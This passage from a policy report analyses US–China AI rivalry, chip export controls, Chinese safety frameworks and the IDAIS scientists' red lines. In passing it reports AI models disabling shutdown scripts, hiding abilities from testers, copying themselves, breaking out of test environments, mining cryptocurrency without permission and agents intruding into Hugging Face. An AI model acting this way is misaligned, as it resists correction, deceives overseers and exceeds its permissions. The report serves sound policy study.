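The reply is that a lead gives the leader time for precautions, as it does in *Racing to the Precipice*. Amodei reasons similarly when he asks for both a slower pace and tighter curbs on China. But the time is useful only if the leader uses it for safety. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China and that AI companies can regulate themselves, as Qi (2026) reports in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. Trump was also reluctant to add guardrails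 because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. The reply fails if Washington is never willing to give up some of its lead for safety.

### Whether threats of sabotage could restrain both

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence that doesn't rely on trust or on a permanent lead. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then the head of Scale AI, a data company.

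Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state close to building superintelligence could dominate other states if it kept control of the system, and would also endanger them if it lost control. The others therefore have good reason to stop the project early. They could start with spying, move on to covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. Each state knows that its own project is vulnerable in this way, so none makes an open bid for dominance. To make this deterrence more stable, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states spell out how they would escalate and that they build data centres away from cities.

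Katzke and Futerman treat the same danger of attack as a reason for two states to agree not to race. Hendrycks and colleagues think the danger could do much to prevent a race even without an agreement.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on timing. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack. A state that sabotages a rival's AI project has to act before the rival finishes, and it has to guess how close the rival is. It may start a war over a false alarm, or wait for certainty and act too late. Sabotage might also only delay the project, since the developer can keep copies of its work at several sites.

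Supporters answer that Cold War deterrence also worked with unclear red lines, and that data centres are vulnerable whether or not anyone has a doctrine about it. These are fair reasons to think the problem through in advance, but they don't show that the threat of sabotage would deter states. There is no well-documented public case of one government sabotaging another's frontier AI project. The strategy would also do little about today's open-weight models, because sabotage can't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

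### Chip controls and copying accusations

The United States has done the most to act on the second position, and it has used legal controls on chip exports to do so. Two days before Trump arrived in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule extending its controls on chip exports to chip rentals. Chinese companies had been using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Under the rule, anyone supplying such chips needs a licence if they know that the data centre will give a Chinese company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The same limit applies to companies from Macau and from other countries under American arms embargoes.

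An H200 counts for about 15,800 of these units, so the limit is equivalent to roughly 760 of them:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760.

If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, 760 of them running at full speed would need about four years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the usual threshold for a frontier model. The rule therefore applies to customers far smaller than a laboratory training a frontier model. A low limit makes it harder to assemble a large training run from many small rentals, and the bureau also counts linked data centres together. But many of the affected customers will be companies that only want to run ordinary AI services.

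The rule allows for licences, which the bureau will consider case by case, and gives companies 90 days to work out whether their existing operations need one, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The rule also adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk of illegal resale to China.

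The licence requirement depends on where a customer has its headquarters and how much computing power it gets, not on how carefully it tests or contains its models, so the controls give Chinese companies no incentive to become safer. They may also make Chinese AI harder to observe. Suppliers now have to keep records on who rents chips abroad, but companies that can't rent abroad will do more of their training in China, where the US government can observe less.

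American officials also accuse Chinese companies of copying. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, September 2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The three security agencies allege that since at least late 2024 these companies have extracted billions of tokens (the small units of text that models process) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, using shared premium subscriptions and grey-market resellers, which the agencies say are known as "transfer stations". The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique. They object to the scale, the evasion of American companies' terms of use, and the central place of copying in the Chinese companies' strategy.

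The agencies add that all this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". That is a much weaker charge than saying the government directed it. The difference matters for judging motives, because a company that copies a competitor to save money has a commercial motive even if an official knows about it.

A criminal case leaves similar doubt about a link to the Chinese state. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied more than 2,000 pages of Google's secrets and founded an AI company in Shanghai, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026). A judge later dismissed the espionage charges, which require that the thief meant or knew the theft would benefit a foreign government, and sentenced him to 12 months for the theft. The Justice Department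 is appealing, Business Standard's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports. In October the State Department nevertheless imposed sanctions on Ding's company and four others. One of them, the start-up investor MiraclePlus, denies ever investing in Ding's company.

Washington has been gentler with its own developers. In September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). It may still improve practice, because a company that breaks a public promise embarrasses itself. But a Chinese official would struggle to treat it as a credible signal, since a company can withdraw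 without legal penalty.

### How Beijing reads the controls

China's Commerce Ministry responded to the November rule by accusing Washington of stretching the idea of national security, abusing export controls and interfering in Chinese companies' trade with other countries. It threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The Foreign Ministry called the rule "economic coercion". In October, when Washington ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, the Commerce Ministry had objected in similar terms and said China's progress came from its own research and investment, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

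Ministries routinely protest against sanctions, so their protests alone are weak evidence. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), a technical document that gives guidance to Chinese developers, is better evidence. Its long list of AI safety risks includes foreign export controls that could cut off the supply of chips and software, and places them close to hidden back doors in chips. The Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security", so this grouping seems more natural in Chinese. Still, the framework lists as a hazard what the United States calls a protection, which is very close to the situation Jervis described.

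Chinese commentators view American calls for caution with the same suspicion. The state-owned newspaper China Daily said Amodei's proposal was meant to blunt China's progress, get favourable policy at home and keep investors excited, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. The experts Qi interviewed thought that the Americans who want to slow down and those who don't both aim to contain China. If that view is common in Beijing, an American offer of restraint would start with very little credibility, especially if it came in the same month as new chip controls.

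Chen Hong, of East China Normal University, described the November rule as hasty and blamed domestic pressure and "departmental power struggles" in Washington, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*. His explanation is less alarming than a deliberate US strategy of encirclement, but a government whose policy depends on infighting can't easily promise what it will do next year.

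Beijing's behaviour has been calmer than its language. Head Topics reports that the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting did not mention the chip restrictions, and Xi said that the two countries should keep unresolved differences from escalating. The Commerce Ministry's protest in October had come with a request to make good use of the AI dialogue. China has responded to the controls partly by building its own chip industry, but it has also let some measures against it pass without a visible response.

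### China's safety rules and tests

TC260 published Framework 3.0 on 14 September 2026, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework's statement of principles gives equal weight to development and security but calls the promotion of innovation the "first priority" (第一要务). It also says AI should remain under human control at all times and calls for work on common principles for catastrophic risks.

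TC260 takes loss of control more seriously than the phrase "first priority" might suggest. The preface to its framework warns that AI is beginning to improve itself recursively and that its speed and direction might exceed what humans can foresee and control. Amodei gave the same reason for slowing down in his essay that month. The framework also describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of test environments and into real systems, and it acknowledges the weaknesses of open models.

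The Korean commentary *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* (OhmyNews, 2026) says that later parts of the framework set out procedures for addressing these worries. Developers would grade risks on a five-level scale. Each agent would get its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person would have to approve high-risk actions. The commentary also says the Chinese list of risks is much wider than the American one, since it includes threats to state ideology and damage to cultural diversity. Chinese and American delegations could therefore agree to discuss "AI safety" and arrive with rather different agendas.

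These are recommendations, according to Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun. China has firmer plans for AI agents. In May 2026 the cyberspace regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy in which they named "operational loss of control" as a risk and told developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. Officials are also drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Tse says would be the first in the world.

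Testing is the other area where China has acted as well as made statements. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 18 language models in seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication and collusion between models. It used yellow lines as early warnings and red lines for unacceptable danger. No model crossed a red line. Some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for deception or self-replication, and most models crossed it for persuasion. For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line. The Foreign Affairs article that QOSHE reproduces compares these findings with those of leading American developers, but judges that China lacks the same technical infrastructure for measuring catastrophic risk. The tests are well over a year old and reveal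 little about current models, but they show that a state-backed Chinese laboratory was looking for the same dangers as American laboratories.

The evidence on China's attitude to slowing down comes mostly from advisers and newspapers. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, was one of the experts who rejected a slowdown in Hong Kong on 2 December. "Development is paramount," he said (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). Responding in September, Guo attacked "fearmongering" and "vicious competition" but did not directly refuse a slowdown. The China Daily editorial that mocked the American proposal also called for the two countries to cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone". Beijing seems opposed to a slowdown designed in California, but it is still unknown whether it would refuse one it had helped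 to design.

### What is binding and what is advisory

| Measure | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|
| **United States** | |
| Chip rule, November 2026 | Exporters, and foreign data centres that use the chips |
| Order against Chinese AI, October 2026 | Federal civilian agencies |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | No company; it guides federal policy |
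| White House accord, September 2026 | Nobody; companies signed voluntarily |
| **China** | |
| Registration of generative AI services | Companies that offer them to the public |
| Policy on agents, May 2026 | Developers, through government direction, though it is not a statute |
| Standard for agent safety | Nobody yet; officials are still drafting it |
| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Nobody; it makes recommendations |

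Binding US federal measures restrict China, while federal measures to make American models safer are voluntary, though some state laws are binding. China's binding rules were written mainly for services offered to the public, and its warnings about catastrophic risk are in advisory documents. Each government can therefore see little in the other's safety measures that it could count on. The advisory status of China's warnings matters less than it might seem, because Chinese companies have strong reasons to follow their regulator's advice. Guidance can also become law, as the draft standard on agents may.

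### How large the capability gap is

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. The estimate used an index that combines many tests. In September, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, gave Anthropic's model a score of 58 on its index, as listed in *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* (2026). Xiaomi claimed 46.3 on the same index for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, ahead of the other open models it cited, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026). The gap of about twelve points is a clear American lead, but it can't be converted directly into months.

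Both estimates cover only released models, and laboratories in both countries have others that outsiders can't test. The American agencies say that Chinese companies have narrowed the gap and cut their costs by copying American models through distillation, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026). If they are right, better defences against copying could widen the gap again. The gap in chips is larger. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind", although he has an interest in showing that the controls work. China leads on price, and many customers have moved from expensive American models to Chinese ones that are good enough for their purposes.

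People have used both a small gap and a large one between American and Chinese AI to argue against restraint. If the gap is seven months, an American can argue that a seven-month pause would give up the lead. If it is several years, he can argue that China has little to offer in a bargain and that Washington should keep going until nobody can catch up. A Chinese official who thinks the gap is small will see a chance to win, and one who thinks it is large will see a slowdown as a way of keeping China in second place. The second official may also wonder, as Huawei's Eric Xu has, whether the most dangerous models are China's problem yet.

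Each of these arguments makes some sense by itself. But someone who opposes restraint whether the gap is small or large isn't relying on the gap, so a better estimate won't change their mind. Their unstated premise is usually that the rival would cheat or that winning is worth the risk. The choice of measure makes this premise easier to leave unstated, because an American who wants to keep the chip controls can cite the large gap in chips, and one who opposes a pause can cite the small gap in models.

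## What Chinese and Western scientists have jointly said

Scientists from the two countries have found it easier to agree than their governments have. Since October 2023 the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have produced five joint statements, and other groups have added papers and open letters. A few dozen invited people signed most of these texts, so they do not necessarily represent the views of the two scientific communities.

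### Ditchley Park and Beijing

The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit in autumn 2023. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University convened it. Bengio and Yao have won the Turing Award, and Zhang is a former president of the search company Baidu. Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) organised the meeting with the non-profit FAR AI and the Ditchley Foundation. Nineteen people signed the statement, four of them with posts in China, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023).

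The signatories wanted governments to make developers register every model above a certain capability level, including open copies and derivatives, and to monitor large data centres and require independent audits. If a system crossed a red line, its operators would have to shut down the system and all its copies immediately. That could work for a model on its developer's own servers, but not for an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. By 2026 the scientists were asking for delays before release instead.

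The English text called AI safety "a global public good" a year before the Venice meeting made the phrase well known. The Chinese version has 共同利益, or "common interest", which is vaguer and has no particular meaning in economics. The Chinese text from Venice instead uses 全球公共产品, the term Beijing also uses for its own initiatives abroad, although the English phrase stayed the same.

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed laboratory, hosted the second meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun, signed the statement this time. So did people from industry, including Zhang Peng, head of Zhipu, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance. The main new result was a list of five red lines.

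### The five red lines

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is short, and several of its terms need fuller definitions.

**Replication and improvement.** An AI system must not be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Building a new system of similar or greater ability also counts, since a model could otherwise train its own successor without breaking the rule. In December 2024, nine months after the Beijing meeting, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reported that two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, had copied themselves in 50% and 90% of trials respectively. The researchers had told the models to do so, which makes it debatable whether the experiment crossed the line as written.

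**Power seeking.** No system should take actions that "unduly increase its power and influence". An agent that rents a second server to finish its work sooner gains a little power, and regulators could reasonably disagree about whether the increase is undue. Alibaba's ROME, which tried to mine cryptocurrency without permission, is easier to judge.

Chinese and Western scientists have jointly said that no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions. Testers can measure the increase by giving one group of people the model and another group only the internet, then comparing how far each gets. They still have to decide how large a difference is "substantial".

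**Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out, by itself, a cyberattack that causes serious financial losses or equivalent harm. This wording forbids having the ability, however the owner uses the system. Read strictly, it would rule out a model that a bank uses only to find flaws in its own software, if the model could also exploit them. A government that wants such models for defence would need a looser rule, perhaps one that restricts who can use them.

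**Deception.** No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross one of the other lines. The other four lines are hard to enforce without this one, because a safety test is of little use if the model can detect it and hide what it can do.

To enforce the lines, the scientists again wanted models to be registered, and now large training runs too. Developers would have to show through tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs that their systems would not cross a line. A country would get access to global markets only if an international audit found that its rules met a common standard.

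Of these, the market condition is the most interesting in light of the earlier games. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state that skipped the safety effort while its rival made it got 3 instead of 2. Suppose losing market access reduces such a state's payoff by *k*. If its rival complies, the state now gets 3 − *k* by skipping the effort and 2 by complying. If its rival doesn't comply, it gets −*k* by skipping the effort and −1 by complying. Any penalty above 1 makes compliance the better choice in both cases, provided the penalty is lifted when a state complies. American chip controls don't work this way because they take no account of safety. Neither government has agreed to let an international auditor decide whether a state has complied.

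### Venice's three proposals

The third meeting, held in Venice from 5 to 8 September 2024, was the first to focus on AI safety as a global public good. The Safe AI Forum, which now organises the dialogues, held it with the Berggruen Institute, a think tank. Policymakers, including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, joined the scientists on the second day, according to EIN Presswire's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024). Signatories included Robinson, Bengio, Hinton, Yao, Tang Jie of Zhipu and Sam Bowman of Anthropic.

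Chinese and Western scientists have jointly asked states to treat AI safety as an area of cooperation, separate from their competition over capabilities. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) makes three proposals based on this request.

Emergency preparedness agreements would connect national safety authorities. Each authority would register advanced models and collect incident reports, and the authorities would agree on tripwires (conditions that trigger a response) and plans for a serious accident. An international body would ensure that every member adopted a minimum set of these measures.

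A safety assurance framework would set early-warning thresholds somewhat below the red lines. Models below these thresholds would need only limited testing, but the developer of a model that exceeded them would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. States could require independent experts to approve the safety case before any further training or release. Monitoring would continue after release, and a model could shut itself down if run in conditions the safety case didn't cover.

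Many governments and philanthropists would fund independent research into ways to check the claims of developers, and eventually of other states, without exposing their secrets.

The proposals depend on one another. Suppose a laboratory in Hangzhou trains a model that scores above the early-warning threshold for help with viruses. The laboratory prepares a safety case, and Chinese experts approve it. The Chinese authority tells its American counterpart, and both already have a plan in case the model's safeguards fail. But Washington has no strong reason to trust the approval unless the research has produced a way to check it.

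The safety case is the weakest part. The same scientists wrote that "we have not yet developed the necessary science" to control very advanced systems. If so, nobody can yet write a high-confidence quantitative safety case for such a system. A strict regulator would then have to refuse approval, so the framework would amount to a moratorium on these systems, while a lenient regulator would accept an argument that proves little. In the statement, the scientists leave this choice to each state, although they ask states to recognise one another's frameworks.

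### From deception to cyberattacks

By July 2025 the scientists thought one of their red lines was already at risk of being crossed. Their fourth meeting, in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July, was about AI systems that deceive the people who build and test them. The Safe AI Forum held it with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Hinton, Bengio, Yao and Russell again signed the statement. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, they said that some existing systems had both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' control. Earlier statements had mostly treated loss of control as a future problem.

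The scientists made three demands. Developers should provide evidence of safety, with testing before release and monitoring afterwards. States should set global red lines that others can verify, with an international body to coordinate standards. Researchers should work on systems that are safe by design, instead of adding safeguards at the end. The important addition was that the red lines be verifiable. A state can check whether a model copied itself in a test more easily than whether its influence grew "unduly", so some of the Beijing lines would need rewriting before anyone could enforce them.

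Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* overstates the Shanghai statement's novelty by describing it as the first global call to keep AI under human control. The Ditchley signatories had already demanded "sufficient human control" in 2023, though the evidence in the Shanghai statement was new.

The Safe AI Forum and the University of Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative hosted the fifth meeting of the dialogues at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang were again among the signatories, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

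The London statement is mostly about people who misuse AI. It predicts that within a year, individuals and groups with very few resources will gain some of the cyberattack abilities that only states used to have. The scientists thought some damage was already likely, and they expected biological misuse to follow more slowly. Controlled studies had found that frontier models helped people with virology protocols substantially more than the internet alone did. In two years, models had also gone from well below PhD-level experts to above them on some laboratory questions.

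The scientists' demands have become more practical. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) says that the leading AI countries, "the US and China in particular", have a special responsibility to coordinate. It calls for governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that trigger tests and a delayed release, and to put those levels in a legal compact. Defenders would get early access to new models so they could repair flaws before attackers had the models. Countries would share signs of AI-enabled attacks, and companies that make DNA to order would have to screen orders for dangerous sequences.

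For open-weight models, the scientists recommended removing the most dangerous biological knowledge from the training data, since users can strip out safeguards that developers add later. They acknowledged that this would slow the spread of the knowledge but not permanently stop it. Their recommendation is still far more realistic than the request made at Ditchley Park to shut down every copy.

Three months after the London meeting, agents in a test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face. The scientists were right to put cyberattacks first, but they expected the attackers to be criminals, terrorists or lone individuals, and mentioned loss of control only as a later risk. The best-known intrusions of 2026 came from developers' own tests. Early access for defenders would probably have done little against these intrusions, because the models had not yet been released. Containment would have done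 more, but the London priorities leave it out.

The English and Chinese versions of the London text also give different figures. The English refers to "trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake", while the official Chinese translation refers to hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The difference has no practical effect because the sentence only urges action. Treaty negotiators would need to be more careful, particularly with words such as "substantially" that are ambiguous even in one language.

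### How the demands changed

| | Ditchley Park, 2023 | Beijing, 2024 | Venice, 2024 | Shanghai, 2025 | London, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Main concern** | Reckless competition, misuse and loss of control | Abilities that no system should have | Catastrophes for which states are unprepared | Systems that deceive their makers | Attackers with few resources |
| **Red lines** | Shut down any system that crosses one | Five named lines | Early-warning thresholds below the lines | Lines that others can verify | Levels of hacking ability that delay release |
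| **Developers must** | Register models and accept audits | Prove that no line will be crossed | Submit a safety case | Test, monitor and design for safety | Test, delay release and control access |
| **States would jointly** | Create a coordination process | Tie market access to an international audit | Prepare for emergencies and fund verification | Set up a body for standards and verification | Share threat data and screen DNA orders |
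| **Money** | A third of AI research budgets for safety | The same | Global funds for independent research | Research on safe design | Public spending on defences |

Over these three years the demands became easier for a ministry to act on. A health ministry can write a rule on DNA orders but would struggle to write one on "power seeking". The demands also became less ambitious. The London text contains neither an equivalent of the market condition from Beijing nor the demand for a third of research budgets. The scientists may have learned what governments might accept, or a more immediate danger may have taken up the whole meeting.

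The London signatories' focus on attackers outside government also helps, because it avoids asking either Washington or Beijing to limit its own cyber operations. Neither government wants terrorists to be able to shut down hospitals, but each may want some offensive abilities for itself.

### Other joint texts

Twenty-five researchers published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in *Science* in May 2024. They included Yao, Zhang, Xue Lan of Tsinghua, and Gao Qiqi, a political scientist then at a Shanghai university. They wanted governments to be ready to license the development of certain powerful systems, halt it if worrying abilities appeared, and require security good enough to keep out state hackers, according to SciTechDaily's *Leading AI Scientists Warn of Unleashing Risks Beyond Human Control*. The security requirement could be awkward between rivals, since American laboratories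 that met it would be keeping out Chinese intelligence, among others, and laboratories in Beijing would be keeping out American intelligence.

Singapore has brought the two sides together on research priorities, which are less contentious than rules. A conference there in April 2025 produced the first Singapore Consensus, which sorted safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. Minlie Huang of Tsinghua contributed. Xue, Yao and Zhang sat on the steering committee for a second meeting in May 2026, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists contributors from Fudan University, Zhejiang University and Huawei.

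In December 2024, more than 20 specialists from at least six countries met privately in Singapore to discuss how to test models for safety. Concordia AI, which co-hosted the workshop, published a summary without attributing remarks to individuals, and warned that the participants did not necessarily endorse all of it. People may speak more freely when they aren't quoted by name, but outsiders can't tell who agreed with what.

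Open letters have reached more people and involved less negotiation. In September 2025, a group of public figures and scientists called on governments to agree on clear and verifiable red lines by the end of 2026. Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing and signed the first three IDAIS statements, supported the call. At the start of December 2026, no such agreement was close.

A month after that call, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a letter demanding a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The letter had over 50,000 signatures when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported on it. Anyone could sign online, so the total is very little evidence of what Chinese researchers think.

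On 13 October 2026, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, led by Hinton and Bengio, proposed an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents. They thought the register should eventually be public, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). Until such a body exists, they wanted developers to use machines with no connection to outside networks when testing models capable of cyberattacks.

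The letter partly matches LeCun's view of the summer's break-ins. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes its description of some incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". However, LeCun did not sign it. Neither press account names a signatory from China, and the number of countries represented doesn't show that there was one. The letter is therefore better evidence of concern among scientists in general than of agreement between Chinese and Western scientists.

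### Whom the signatories represent

The organisers of IDAIS choose whom to invite, and people who consider the risks exaggerated have little reason to attend. Bengio, Yao, Russell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield signed each of the first four statements, so these are weaker evidence of consensus than statements from four independent groups would be. The Chinese signatories are an impressive group, but they do not include Gao Wen, the government adviser who rejected a slowdown at the Hong Kong forum.

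The joint statements disprove the claim that nobody important in China takes these dangers seriously. In 2023 it was not obvious that Chinese scientists would publicly endorse an English text about existential risk, or that the head of a Chinese AI company would sign a list of things his models should never do. The statements are therefore a little more valuable than sceptics might think if they see only worried people agreeing with each other. They don't show what most Chinese researchers think, and a proper survey would be more useful for finding that out than a sixth meeting.

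Several signatories have held official posts. Fu Ying is a former vice foreign minister of China. Wei Kai and Hu Naying, who signed in Shanghai, work at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. Such people are unlikely to sign anything they expect Beijing to dislike, so their signatures are weaker evidence of independent opinion but better evidence of what the government will tolerate. No one from the American AI Safety Institute or the Treasury signed the first four statements, so the dialogues have had a more direct route to officials in Beijing than in Washington.

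Signing these statements requires very little of a company. Zhipu's chief executive signed the Beijing red lines, and a co-founder of StepFun signed in Shanghai. American security agencies accuse both companies of copying American models, which is separate from safety but will not help American officials trust them. No leading developer in either country has published accounts showing that it spends a third of its research budget on safety.

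### What the Pugwash meetings achieved

Gardels compares the dialogues to Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein's 1955 manifesto against nuclear war. The manifesto led to a 1957 conference in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, where 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met, including the Chinese physicist Zhou Peiyuan. The Pugwash conferences have continued since, and people who think scientists can help rival governments agree usually cite them.

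Their clearest effect on policy concerned nuclear testing. By the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how to monitor a ban. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors on Soviet territory, but Soviet leaders regarded them as spies. In September 1962 American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference proposed sealed, automatic earthquake detectors, which they called black boxes. That December Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered President Kennedy three of these stations and two or three inspections a year.

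Kennedy wanted more inspections, and the two sides never agreed on how many to allow. The treaty they signed in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground. An idea from a scientists' meeting had reached both leaders in about three months, but it didn't lead to the agreement it was meant for.

The other case often cited is the 1972 treaty that limited defences against ballistic missiles. Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist at Cornell, argued in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that American scientists had persuaded their Soviet colleagues, at Pugwash and similar meetings, that such defences would make each side build more missiles to get through them. The Americans had made this argument at a conference in India in 1964, but the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still rejected it in June 1967 when President Johnson and his defence secretary put it to him.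 By 1972 Moscow also had more practical reasons to sign, including the cost of its own system and the prospect of a better American one. The scientists may have prepared Soviet officials to accept the idea, but it is hard to show that the treaty depended on the scientists' efforts.

In 1961 the staff of a US Senate subcommittee portrayed the Pugwash conferences as useful to Soviet propaganda. American participants in IDAIS could face a similar charge because several of their Chinese counterparts work for state institutions.

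The black boxes addressed a specific problem on which negotiators were already stuck. Most of the IDAIS demands are broader, and until September 2026 the two governments had no official negotiation in which to use them. The nearest equivalent is the verification research that the Venice signatories wanted. The Pugwash scientists also had an easier audience in one respect, because governments owned all the nuclear weapons, whereas an AI scientist who persuades a president still has to worry about what several companies will do.

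### Traces in policy

Participants and international bodies have claimed that the dialogues influenced governments. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) reports that Ya-Qin Zhang, one of the convenors, said after the Venice meeting that many governments, including China's, had used IDAIS statements as a source for their policies and regulations. He did not name a regulation. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, says the Ditchley and Beijing statements "informed subsequent official (Track 1) negotiations", but this claim is also too general to check.

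*Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the organisers' account of the Beijing meeting, says that the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm". This shows that the scientists had access to senior officials, but not that the officials would act on the proposal.

There is some firmer evidence of the Beijing statement's influence, though not in binding law. A World Economic Forum (2025) article on behavioural red lines refers directly to the statement. The article's examples are unauthorised self-replication, breaking into computer systems and help with weapons of mass destruction, all close to lines on the Beijing list. This documents influence on a discussion among experts, not on a government.

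The Shanghai AI Laboratory's use of yellow and red lines in its 2025 tests is a more promising case. The scheme closely resembles the early-warning thresholds and red lines of the Venice statement, which two of the laboratory's researchers had signed, so the statement seems likely to have influenced it. However, the Venice signatories were building on the safety policies of American companies, and the laboratory could have borrowed the idea directly from those policies.

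CAICT is another possible route of influence. On 26 July 2025, the day after the Shanghai meeting ended, it and several partners released a new version of the safety commitments that Chinese AI companies had made in December 2024. The new version added international cooperation and the prevention of frontier risks. Two CAICT employees had just signed the IDAIS statement, which covered similar subjects. But the meeting itself can't have caused the additions, because such a document takes more than a day to draft, and CAICT's existing plans may just as easily have made its staff willing to sign.

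In other cases, the only sign of the scientists' influence is similar wording. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) lists AI that replicates itself and seeks power among its risks, six months after the scientists in Beijing had proposed red lines against both. In a 2026 speech, Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control", as quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by an American group that campaigns for a halt to superintelligence. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun wanted safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat. Researchers had used such phrases for years before the first IDAIS meeting, so Chinese officials could have taken them from other sources.

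The same caution applies on the American side. Bessent's promise in May 2026 to keep advanced models away from terrorists came a month after the London statement and has much the same aim, but a Treasury secretary could easily have arrived at that aim without the scientists. The incident channel of September 2026 resembles part of Venice's first proposal, but AI agents had broken into several organisations that summer, which is probably enough to explain why it was set up.

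The more unusual demands are a better test of the statements' influence. If the statements had strongly shaped policy, some government would by now have tied market access to an international safety audit, but none has. No government has adopted the spending target of one third either, although the 2024 *Science* paper called for the same share. Many other people were also recommending the ideas that have spread, such as testing before release and reporting incidents.

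## What the two governments have agreed

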